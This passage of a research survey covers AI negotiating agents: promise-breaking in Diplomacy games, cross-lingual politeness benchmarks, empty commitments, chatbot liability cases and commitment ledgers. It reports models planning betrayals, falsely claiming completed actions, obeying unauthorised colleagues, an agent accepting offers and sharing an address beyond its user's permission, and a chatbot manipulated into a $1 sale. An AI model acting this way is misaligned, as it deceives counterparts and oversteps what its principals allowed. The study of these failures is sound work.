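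The kinds of promises models broke fit this explanation. Models broke between 60% and 78% of promises to support an ally or join an attack, which require a correct order at the right moment. They broke far fewer promises to stay neutral, which a player can usually keep by doing nothing. The researchers suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most, but the difficulty of keeping them could produce much the same pattern.

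However, difficulty does not explain most of the gap between Kimi-K2 and Gemini. Kimi-K2 broke 30% of its promises of neutrality and 49% of its promises of defence, compared with 10% and 19% for Gemini. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of the gap. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each kind at its own rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

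After each negotiation, the software already prompts the model to note which agreed moves it intends to carry out. Researchers could improve the measurement by comparing these notes with the model's orders to tell planned betrayals from failed attempts to keep a promise. A buyer should make the same distinction when an AI supplier misses a delivery, because a supplier that tried and failed may need a better ordering system, while one that never intended to deliver needs replacing.

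Even a perfect measurement would not show how the models behave in ordinary business, because the standard prompt gave them the goal of world domination and instructions to expand aggressively. Experienced players also expect some betrayal.

Whether an AI negotiator keeps its word may also depend on its opponent. In one game, Kimi-K2 demanded that a weaker model playing Italy withdraw its armies, then invaded after Italy complied. In another, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against OpenAI's stronger o3, gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and lost more territory the next turn. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, but a company that tests its agent only against strong opponents might miss how it treats small suppliers.

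### Sounding like a human ally

If models learn to negotiate more like people, their promises may become more persuasive without becoming more reliable. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared the tactics of human players with those of three small models, with between 8 billion and 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model wrote a single reply at each of 1,000 points taken from human games, rather than playing full games. Another model then labelled the replies for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring.

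All three models differed from people, most consistently in how they shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance. Training them on 18,420 human messages brought their style closer to people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but they still had difficulty with reassurance.

Li and colleagues trained their model only on messages from turns in which the player gained territory, and did not check whether the player had kept any promises. Some of those gains may have come from attacking a trusting ally. A model trained this way could learn to reassure people just before betraying them, although the study did not test for that.

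In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more territory, but the correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.24. Players in a strong position may have had more to discuss. These correlations therefore give a company little reason to teach its agent to apologise more, and they give a counterpart even less reason to trust an agent that apologises more.

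### What did warmth gain and cost?

A competition run by MIT researchers tested friendliness on a much larger scale. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent then negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so only their instructions differed.

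GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth, defined as friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of other people's needs. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, warmer agents also earned more points on average. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, while dominant agents claimed more.

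These results are compatible. Suppose a cold agent closes half of its negotiations and earns 60 points from each deal, while a warm agent closes 80% and earns 50. The warm agent gets less from each deal but averages 40 points per negotiation, compared with the cold agent's 30. The warm agent is therefore the better choice when the alternative to a deal is poor, but a buyer with five other suppliers to call might prefer the cold agent.

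Part of the apparent disadvantage of warmth may come from which negotiations ended in a deal. If warm agents reached deals in difficult negotiations that would otherwise have failed, and there was little to share in them, those deals would lower their average even if warmth did no harm in the others. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who asked for a friendly agent may have written better instructions in other ways, for example about how to prepare.

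The agents' ratings of their counterparts correlated moderately with human ratings (0.54), so people may respond to warmth much as the agents did. The competition did not test whether people would be right to trust a warm agent, because each negotiation ended with an agreement or a refusal and no agent had to carry out a deal.

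## Do language models treat commitments differently from one language to another?

A company that has tested its negotiating agent in English may also want to use it in Tehran or Seoul. The agent's model then has to recognise local conventions, such as an offer that nobody means literally, and act on them when it replies. Its bargaining may also shift with the language for reasons unrelated to convention, for instance because an instruction sounds stricter in English than in Korean. So an agent that closes more deals in Korean may not have learned Korean conventions.

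### The taxi driver who says "be my guest"

At the end of a ride in Iran, the driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." Most Iranians would recognise this as taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying, as the driver expects. An outsider might thank him and get out, leaving him without his fare. The driver can't easily ask for it without admitting that he never meant the offer.

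*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test built from 450 such scenes. Each scene gives the model the setting, who the two people are and what the other person has just said, and the model replies in its own words. Taarof is expected in about 70% of the scenes. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and refusing it could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched an expected response based on academic and cultural sources. The researchers checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 94% of them.

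The researchers tested five models and gave 30 of the scenes to three groups of 11 people. Heritage speakers are people of Iranian background who grew up elsewhere.

| | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

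The models did about as well as polite foreigners. They mostly took the other person's words at face value, which works only when taarof is out of place. Native speakers also departed from the expected response almost one time in five, so even an agent with a perfect score could not be sure what a particular driver wants.

Many of the scenes involve compliments or who gets the better chair, so the overall score is weak evidence of how often a model would accept the free ride. DeepSeek V3 scored 64.3% on scenes about payment but did poorly on requests.

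Polite replies often failed to meet Persian expectations. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met those expectations. A company that checked its agent's messages only for rudeness would miss most of these errors.

Some of the correct replies were also given for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o matched the expected response 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man. In one scene a woman offers to pay for dinner, and GPT-4o insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although nobody had told the model that it was a man. An Iranian friend would also have insisted, but out of taarof, which in this scene applies to men and women alike. A model that follows GPT-4o's rule might accept at once if a man offered to pay.

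### What Persian prompts and extra training changed

All five models did better when the researchers translated the scenes into Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% on the scenes that call for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25, and the two smallest models gained 11 to 13. The customs were the same in both versions, so the models must have learned more about taarof than their English replies showed.

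The English scenes named Iran as their setting, but removing the name made little difference to the three larger models, which suggests that they had hardly been using it. This matters for trade because an Iranian exporter and a foreign buyer will often negotiate in English, where the models were least likely to apply what they knew. It is also unclear how much taarof the exporter would use in English with a foreigner, which TaarofBench does not test.

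Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, testing it on 105 scenes kept out of its training. It initially scored 37.2% on the scenes that call for taarof. Its score rose to 57.6% with 12 worked examples in the prompt, and to 59.0% with training on labelled replies. With direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, it rose to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score.

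There is no sign that the model learned to refuse everything, which could have produced much of that gain. The percentages imply that taarof was out of place in 27 of the 105 test scenes, and on these the model went from 17 correct replies to 19 after the preference training. However, 27 scenes are too few to rule out a small increase in refusals. GPT-4 also wrote many of the training pairs and judged the results, which may have inflated the trained model's scores.

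### Are newer models better at hints?

The five models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of TaarofBench on current ones. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still uses the 2025 result as its example of a model being polite but culturally wrong. On newer tests of related skills, the best model does very well.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin. Some questions concern indirect speech, such as remarking that the kitchen is warm to get someone to open a window. On short scenes written for the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the speaker's meaning 97% of the time in English and 100% in Chinese. Every model did worse on dialogue from television comedies, and most scored below the average of ten native speakers. But Gemini beat that average in five of six comparisons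 on humour, irony and broken conversational rules, and came within about a point of it in the sixth.

In another part of the test, which is closer to a negotiator's problem, the model reads a question and an indirect reply and decides whether the reply means yes or no. Gemini was right 86% of the time in English and 89% in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. The eight models averaged about 70% in both languages. Cao and colleagues did not give these questions to people, so some of the errors may come from replies that people would also find unclear. Still, an agent that misread one reply in seven would cancel some good orders and wait for some parts that would never arrive.

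The language a model's developers work in also seemed to matter. Over the whole test, four models from Chinese companies averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while four from American companies fell from 66% to 56%. The three Llama models account for almost all of that fall, since the fourth American model, Gemini, scored within a point of its English result in Chinese. A buyer should therefore test the specific model it plans to use in the language it will be used in.

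When the models misinterpreted the television dialogue, they chose the literal meaning more often than people did when they were wrong. Prompting a model to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of literal errors. On the short scenes, however, other misinterpretations then made up more of the remaining errors, so a model can reject the literal meaning of "we'll look into it" and still misinterpret the phrase.

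Tests in less-studied languages found clearer failures. For *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one, a woman answers an invitation with *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try"). Models predicted that she meant to come, but the native speakers understood a polite refusal. Models also took *poyittu varam* ("I will go and come back"), a ritual farewell, as a literal promise to return at once, a mistake that would lead an agent to record a commitment when someone was only saying goodbye.

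These results come from five models with downloadable weights, and the leading closed models might do better. One native speaker per language wrote the items, though the whole team reviewed them. Each item also has only one accepted answer, so a model gets no credit for allowing that some people who say "let's see, I'll try" mean it.

*VakyArth* also suggests that multiple-choice scores may overstate how well models understand hints. Every model in every language did better when choosing among four interpretations than when judging whether a given interpretation followed from what someone had said. A negotiator reading a supplier's email has no list of interpretations to choose from. Translating a phrase well was a separate skill. Some English translations were fluent but lost the speaker's point, and the automatic scores that developers use to check translations could miss this. If a mediator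 translated the woman's answer as "she will try to come", every word would be right, but the host would wrongly expect her.

An AI negotiator also has to refuse things itself. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a 56-item Japanese test in which a model completes a refusal, and blunt but grammatical refusals count as wrong. That standard is sensible between Japanese colleagues, but an agent that applied it to every customer would give indirect refusals to foreigners who cannot recognize them as refusals.

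### Knowing a custom without acting on it

The gains from Persian prompts suggest that models can have learned a convention and still fail to use it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, separated knowledge of a convention from its use by testing a simpler one, units of measurement. In their test, a user mentions something that hints at a country, such as a French shop, and later asks what temperature a picture shows. The model should answer "40 °C" to a French user and "104 °F" to an American.

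After one hint, the best models from each developer named the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. They were much less reliable at choosing the right unit. When the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering, the gap mostly closed for the larger models. Those models could already identify the country and knew which unit it used, but they needed a prompt to combine the two.

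The same instruction would be riskier for promises. People in France all use Celsius, but they do not all mean the same thing by "I'll try", so an agent that inferred a supplier's country and applied that country's customs would be relying on a national average.

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested customs directly, including taarof. Seven small models correctly answered an average of 77% of factual questions, but only 55% of questions that required them to apply a custom in a new situation. The gap overstates how often models know a custom but fail to apply it, because the factual questions also covered history and geography, which a model might know without having learned the custom in question.

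The paired questions are a better test because each pair describes someone following a custom, such as standing up when elders arrive, and someone breaking it, such as staying seated for comfort. Qwen2-7B accepted 84% of the correct versions but rejected only 19% of the violations. Because it said yes to most questions of both kinds, its high score on the correct versions is little evidence of cultural knowledge.

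Further training on Persian text made this worse. Llama 3.1 accepted 63% of the appropriate behaviour and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, a version of Llama 3.1 with additional Persian training, accepted 91% of the appropriate behaviour but rejected only 30% of the violations. Average accuracy across the two kinds of question fell from 68% to about 61%. An earlier Dorna model also did no better than plain Llama on the TaarofBench scenes that call for taarof. A model that writes better Persian may therefore be no better at telling whether a Persian offer is sincere.

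### The same goods in English and Korean

The tests so far ask models to interpret or answer a remark. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) instead had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash, one as buyer and one as seller, negotiate over 12 items from Craigslist, an American website for classified ads. Each side had a private target price. Some buyers were told to be cooperative or headstrong, and some sellers were told they needed cash quickly. The items, targets and rules were the same in both languages, and 430 of the 432 negotiations produced usable results.

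| Buyer's instructions | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| No added personality | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Telling the seller that it needed cash quickly raised agreement from 50.0% to 79.9%, and switching from English to Korean had almost as large an effect. Buyers opened with nearly the same offers in both languages, but the results differed later, mostly because sellers conceded more in Korean. If the buyer's target were $80 and the seller's $100, the extra concession would be worth about $7.

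Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, averaging about $85 on the same scale, compared with about $90 in English. Eom and Khandwekar warn that this comparison may mislead, because different negotiations ended in deals in the two languages. But cooperative buyers reached a deal almost every time in both, so this problem barely affects the comparison for them. When their sellers were in no hurry, the average price was about $99 in English and $94 in Korean. When the sellers needed cash, it was about $95 and $89. A company that sold through this agent would probably have earned less in Korean for the same goods.

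The Korean-speaking agents showed only slight signs of following Korean norms of courtesy. A second model labelled each turn, and by its labels sellers softened 11.7% of their face-threatening moves in Korean, compared with 3.6% in English. But they still made about 88% of those moves bluntly in Korean, and both sides almost never hinted in either language. Agents that had learned to refuse indirectly would have hinted more. The softer wording may have accompanied the concessions without causing them.

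### Could the translated instructions explain it?

Eom and Khandwekar translated the agents' private instructions along with the conversation. The English instructions for headstrong buyers were to "anchor firmly" on their target and concede "slowly and reluctantly". If the Korean wording is milder, those buyers would make more deals in Korean even if the language of the bargaining had no effect.

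That cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest gap was among buyers with no personality instructions. When their sellers also had no urgent need for cash, 11.1% of negotiations succeeded in English and 50.0% in Korean. Even these buyers, however, were given their target price in a translated sentence. In 28 of the 32 failed English negotiations of this kind, the buyer treated its target as a hard limit and walked away. The Korean words for "target price" may have sounded more like a goal than a limit. If so, much of the result comes from how a model interprets one phrase in its instructions, which has little to do with how it treats a counterpart.

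Eom and Khandwekar propose giving instructions in one language and holding the negotiation in the other, to separate the effect of the instructions' language from that of the negotiation's. They would also like to pair a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, because both sides always used the same language and either could have produced the change.

A repeat with another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, found a weaker effect. Agreement rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, but the margin of error for this difference reached down to zero. Sellers again conceded more in Korean. The increase was about the same for all three kinds of buyer, whereas with Gemini there was no increase with cooperative buyers. Twelve of the negotiations meant to be in Korean took place in English, but leaving them out did not change the gap.

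### Bargaining in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

In an earlier experiment, *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) left the instructions in English. They planned 4,320 games between pairs of older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one type of game, a proposer offers a way to split 100 units, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing.

Players accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati, though the difference between Hindi and English could be due to chance. Negotiations also took longer in all three Indian languages. Translated rules cannot explain this, since the rules stayed in English. However, only the models in the Indian-language games were told to "speak and bargain only in" the language and to "negotiate accordingly", and this extra instruction may be enough to make them bargain longer.

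Comparing the Indian languages with one another avoids this problem, because the instruction was the same for all of them. Proposers offered an average of 38 units in Punjabi, 43 in Gujarati and 45 in Hindi. The Punjabi offers remained the lowest when the researchers reworded the instruction or wrote it in the language itself. This is better evidence that the language of the conversation changes how models bargain, at least for these models. The results don't show that Punjabi speakers are less generous, and Sinha and colleagues warn against using them to describe real people.

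The direction of the effect also depended on the game. When the models bought and sold an object, they agreed slightly more often in the Indian languages than in English, and at least 97% of negotiations succeeded in every language. In a third game they exchanged more resources in the Indian languages, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as richer exploration. But the two players' average totals added up to 60 in every language, so the extra trading did not make them better off as a pair.

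A fixed cultural habit, such as avoiding refusals, would probably have shifted acceptance in the same direction in more than one game. The scattered results fit better with models having learned slightly different patterns from the text available in each language. Those patterns may be accidents of what people wrote online.

### Negotiating in German and thinking in English

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, tested models in English, German and Italian on three games, including one in which players divide items they value differently. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it followed the rules and how good the outcome was. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, GPT-5 averaged 95 in English, 94 in German and 88 in Italian. With reasoning turned off, it averaged between 57 and 64. Reasoning made much more difference than language, though it raised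 the cost by nearly 400%.

Language mattered more for some weaker models. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59 at dividing items in English, 42 in German and 29 in Italian. The score also falls when a model breaks the game's strict formatting rules, so DeepSeek may not have bargained worse in Italian. A company would want to know whether bargaining or formatting caused the drop, because software can fix a formatting error much more easily than a bad concession.

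The models with downloadable weights almost always reasoned in English, even while negotiating in another language. They reasoned in German in only 6% of the German games and in Italian in 3% of the Italian ones. Claude 4 reasoned in the language of the game 84% of the time in both German and Italian. GPT-5's reasoning is not visible, so the published version, *The Price of Thought* (2026), limits the claim about consistency to one leading commercial model.

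An agent that reasons in English may translate a supplier's polite German evasion before interpreting it, and could lose the convention that marks it as an evasion. Hakimov and colleagues caution that models may not understand culturally specific ideas well in English. Their games could not show whether agents misread polite evasions this way, because the games included none.

### A promise to break in two languages

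None of these experiments tested whether a model would keep a promise. The Craigslist negotiations ended when the two sides agreed, so neither had to carry out the deal. The experiments on broken announcements gave models many chances to break their word, but didn't compare languages or conventions. Gemini made more deals in Korean, but these results don't show whether it would honour them.

The missing experiment would have to vary the language and the convention separately. In the shared-lake game, for example, players could say in Hindi or in English that they will "try" to catch only two fish, and the instructions could state whether players in that group treat "I'll try" as a promise. If a model caught more fish in Hindi than in English under either convention, the difference would come from the language. If it caught more only where "I'll try" did not count as a promise, it would be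 following the convention, and the other players would have no reason to feel cheated.

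## Who is bound by an AI agent's promise, and who can release it?

A buyer's AI agent writes to a supplier, "I'll confirm the order on Friday, and we'll pay within ten days." In any language, the supplier needs to know whether the agent will be able to confirm on Friday, whether the buyer's firm now owes payment within ten days, and who could later call the deal off. These are separate questions. A firm may owe something its agent had no means of delivering, and it cannot release itself from that obligation by telling the agent to forget it.

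### Promises the agent has no means of keeping

Many chat assistants run only when someone writes to them. If such an agent promises to do something on Friday but has no tool for scheduling tasks, it will do nothing that day unless a message happens to arrive. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment, a promise to act later that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out. A company can look for empty commitments before it deploys the agent, without waiting for a promise to be broken, because they are already empty when the agent makes them.

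The researchers sent 293 requests to four small models (8 to 14 billion parameters) and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Some asked for a reminder to pay the rent, and others asked for someone to contact the user about a charge. In the simplest setup, the model had no tools and no information about when it would run. Other setups added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

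In the barest setup, 45.9% of the small models' replies failed. Most of these contained an empty promise, but 8.7% of all replies falsely claimed that the model had already done something, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol usually admitted that it could not help, and only 4.4% of its replies failed. It was also the study's judge, so it graded its own replies.

The figure for the small models is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. The judge sometimes mistook an honest refusal or a question for an empty promise. After correcting for this, Tang and colleagues estimate that the rate is at least 31.5%. The researchers also wrote just over half of the requests themselves, and these produced the most failures. The rate was 26.2% on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

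Tang and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model the facts about its runtime, giving it rules for using its tools, and having a checker find bad replies for the model to rewrite. The table gives approximate results for the small models. A needless refusal means the model declined something it could have done.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
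|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| Facts about the runtime | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Rules for using tools | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Checking replies and rewriting the bad ones looks best, but the same checker picked out the bad replies and scored the rewrites, so the result is probably overstated. A rewrite also only withdraws the promise and doesn't schedule anything. That still helps a supplier, who can plan around "I can't follow up on Friday, so please write to me then."

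The checker also counts "I'll get back to you" as a promise, even where people say it only to end a conversation politely, so some of the failures it found might not mislead anyone.

### Does the agent's word bind its principal?

The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. Under the policy on another page of the website, customers could not claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

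In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, though people often cite the case as if it had enforced the chatbot's promise. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline had been careless, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and that doing so had caused a loss. Someone enforcing a contract does not usually have to prove any of this. A traveller who claimed misrepresentation but would have bought the same ticket anyway might have recovered nothing.

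A German court reasoned similarly in May 2026. A beauty company's chatbot had falsely described the company's two managing doctors as specialists in plastic surgery, and the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. In a judgment that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot as a technical means under the company's control. The company had stopped the false answers without difficulty after a complaint. The case concerned misleading advertising, not promises, and the court gave permission to appeal.

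A Chinese ruling from January 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the offer did not bind the developer, because an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's representative. Another reason, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, was that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to speak for it.

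The facts of the cases may explain the difference better than the countries do. Air Canada put its chatbot online to answer customers' questions, and the chatbot answered one of them wrongly. The Chinese developer ran a general-purpose chatbot and had not set it up to settle claims for compensation. A Chinese manufacturer that set up an agent to buy steel would find it much harder to argue that it had not authorised the agent to make offers.

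The UN commission on trade law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a set of rules for contracts made by software, in 2024 and published it with a guide the next year (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under its rules, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. An automated message counts as the act of whoever used the system to send it, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

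Under an optional article, the other side may not rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a supplier's agent that normally sells brackets for $10 offers them for $9, the buyer can probably hold the supplier to that price. If the agent offers them for ten cents, the buyer should realise that something has gone wrong.

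Custom helps decide the cases in between, because the guide lists trade usages and the parties' past practices among the evidence of what a user could have expected. An agent's promise to take back unsold stock might be ordinary in one trade and an obvious malfunction in another.

American law accepted contracts made by software long before language models. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Legislators were thinking of programs with fixed rules, and neither law settles when a model's improvised concession is attributable to its user.

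DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American decision comparable to the Canadian and German ones by June 2026, but it describes a 2025 California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Absurd promises are the easiest cases. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) discusses a user who manipulated a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and argues that nobody could reasonably have believed in that sale. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop's chatbot that granted an 80% discount without authority. It is harder to say what a customer should believe about that offer, and no court had to decide because the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

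Lawyers also disagree about whether the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, should apply to AI agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the standard American restatement of that law. DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument of its user because agency requires two persons. She still thinks courts could borrow the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a principal who has led outsiders to reasonably believe that someone may act on the principal's behalf. Mik replies that customers may not see a company and its bot as two parties. She adds that if the bot is a tool, its user is liable without the doctrine.

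Instructions that the supplier never saw are unlikely to protect the buyer on either view. The two views differ more when the agent promises something outlandish. Apparent authority binds the buyer only if the supplier reasonably believed the agent had authority. Treating the agent as a tool involves no such test, so any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the optional article in the model law. Apparent authority is also hard to apply when two AI agents negotiate with each other, since there may be no person on the other side who believes anything.

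### What diplomats do about a negotiator's authority

An agent can do things its user did not mean to allow. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle messages about a keyboard he was selling. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Muse accepted a lower price, sent the buyer Robb's address and wrote "Yep I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, although Robb was out. Robb says that letting Muse manage conversations did not include letting it accept offers. The buyer could not have known, because the messages came from Robb's account in the first person.

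Governments have long had to deal with envoys who might promise more than they were authorized to. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a negotiator generally needs "full powers", a document from the state naming who may act for it and what that person may do. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need this document. If someone without authority concludes a treaty, it has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

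The convention also separates agreeing on a text from agreeing to be bound by it. When negotiators initial a text, they normally confirm only that it is the one they negotiated. Many treaties bind a state only once it has ratified them, which gives a parliament or cabinet time to refuse. Until then, a state that has signed must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

A state usually cannot escape a treaty by citing a restriction on its negotiator's authority unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. A company could follow the same rule without revealing the most it would pay. Its agent could write "a manager must approve any price," which discloses only that the agent cannot close the deal. Writing "I can go up to $11" would tell the supplier what to charge.

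A senior official's word can bind a state even without any of these formalities. In July 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish envoy that Norway would make no difficulties about Denmark's plans for Greenland. A diplomat might mean such an assurance as a courtesy. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Ihlen's assurance bound Norway, because a foreign minister had given it in reply to an official request on a matter within his responsibilities.

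An AI agent has no rank by which a counterpart could judge its authority, so it needs something closer to a diplomat's full powers, a document stating what it may agree to, until when, and who must approve the rest. It could also mark each message as a proposal, as wording agreed subject to approval, or as a binding acceptance. The drawback of disclosing these limits is that a supplier may hold back its best price from an agent that cannot accept it, fearing that the manager will ask for another concession. A mediator cannot commit either side. If a delegation says that it will recommend a draft to its government and an AI mediator reports that "they have accepted," the mediator is reporting a decision that the government has not yet made.

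### Who can cancel the promise?

After an agent makes a promise, its principal may change their mind, or a colleague of the promisee may write that the promised action is no longer needed. Wei and colleagues tested whether models can identify who may release them from a promise. They scripted 1,440 episodes in a workplace chat, used a quarter of them to tune the prompts and the judge, and reported results from the other 1,080. In each episode, the assistant had promised a team member to do something once a condition held. In most, someone then called it off, either the team member, a colleague whom the team member had named to decide, an unrelated colleague, a manager or a bot.

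Without a policy on who may cancel a promise, the six models tested made opposite mistakes. When an unrelated colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, usually without asking the person they had promised. Obedience to the colleague explains only part of this, because the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of promises, respectively, when nobody had cancelled.

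Smaller models carried out promises even after the promisee had cancelled them directly. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few messages later when the condition came true. When the promisee cancelled and a colleague then wrote "go ahead with it after all", five of the six models obeyed the colleague at least two-thirds of the time.

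A one-paragraph policy stated that only the person who had asked for the promise, or someone they named, could cancel it. This mostly fixed the problem in larger models, which began to check with the promisee, but not in smaller ones, because they already accepted the cancellation and then lost track of it. Reminding a model whom it owed often made this worse, because a note that the promise was "open" and owed to Alice stayed in the model's context after Alice had cancelled, and the model acted on the note.

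The researchers then gave five of the models a commitment ledger, a list that each model keeps for itself. Each entry records the promise, the person it was made to, its status (open, released, done or on hold), and who changed that status. The model sees the list after every message. With the ledger and no policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of released promises, down from 67%. But in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, the models also recorded releases by people who had no right to give them, and then dropped those promises.

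The ledger and the policy worked best together. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of episodes correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both, under a strict standard that sometimes also required it to tell the promisee what had happened. With the policy alone, this model had carried out more released promises than with no policy, which may be why adding the ledger helped it so much. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 points, and each of those gains could be due to chance.

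A ledger might also help in court. DeMott suggests that the law could treat a principal as knowing whatever its AI agent knows. But Mik doubts this would work, partly because knowledge stored in a model's weights is hard to extract, whereas anyone can read a ledger entry dated 3 March that records a promise of 500 brackets.

The test was in English, and it counted hints such as "looks like we won't need a room after all" as releases. Under taarof, the promisee's first "please don't trouble yourself" may be only a courtesy, and an agent that recorded it as a release would let down someone who still expected the favour.

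Negotiation also differs from this workplace in who writes the policy. Wei and colleagues let the operator's policy name people who may release a promise, which is reasonable when the operator, the promisee and the assistant belong to one organisation. But a buyer's policy cannot release the buyer from what it owes a supplier. If the buyer tells its agent to forget the order, the agent may have to stop, but it should record this as a cancellation by the promisor, which could be a breach, and tell the supplier.

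### When a family or a firm holds the power

Wei and colleagues tested a rule that lets anyone with the power to release someone from a promise use it alone. But families, firms and councils of elders often hold this power jointly, and even neighbouring legal traditions disagree about what one member can do.

Suppose two sisters order a piano together, and one of them writes to the shop's agent, "Please cancel it." Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, one of several people who were jointly promised something can normally release the promisor. Under section 432 of the German Civil Code, which applies when a debtor owes several people something indivisible, a release by one of them does not affect the others. So the message could end the shop's obligation to both sisters in Ohio, while in Hamburg the shop could still be obligated to the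 other sister.

A family can also divide a claim among its members. E. E. Evans-Pritchard's *Kinship and Marriage among the Nuer* (1951) describes marriages in what is now South Sudan for which the groom's side owed cattle to relatives on both sides of the bride's family, with particular kin entitled to particular animals. The bride's father could presumably waive his claim to the cattle owed to him, but not to those owed to his wife's brother. An AI agent that recorded the father as the only promisee would wrongly treat his release as cancelling the whole debt.

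A ledger could handle these cases if it listed groups whose joint agreement is enough, instead of individuals. Let *W* be that list. A promise ends once everyone in at least one group in *W* has agreed to release it. For sisters Ana and Bea:

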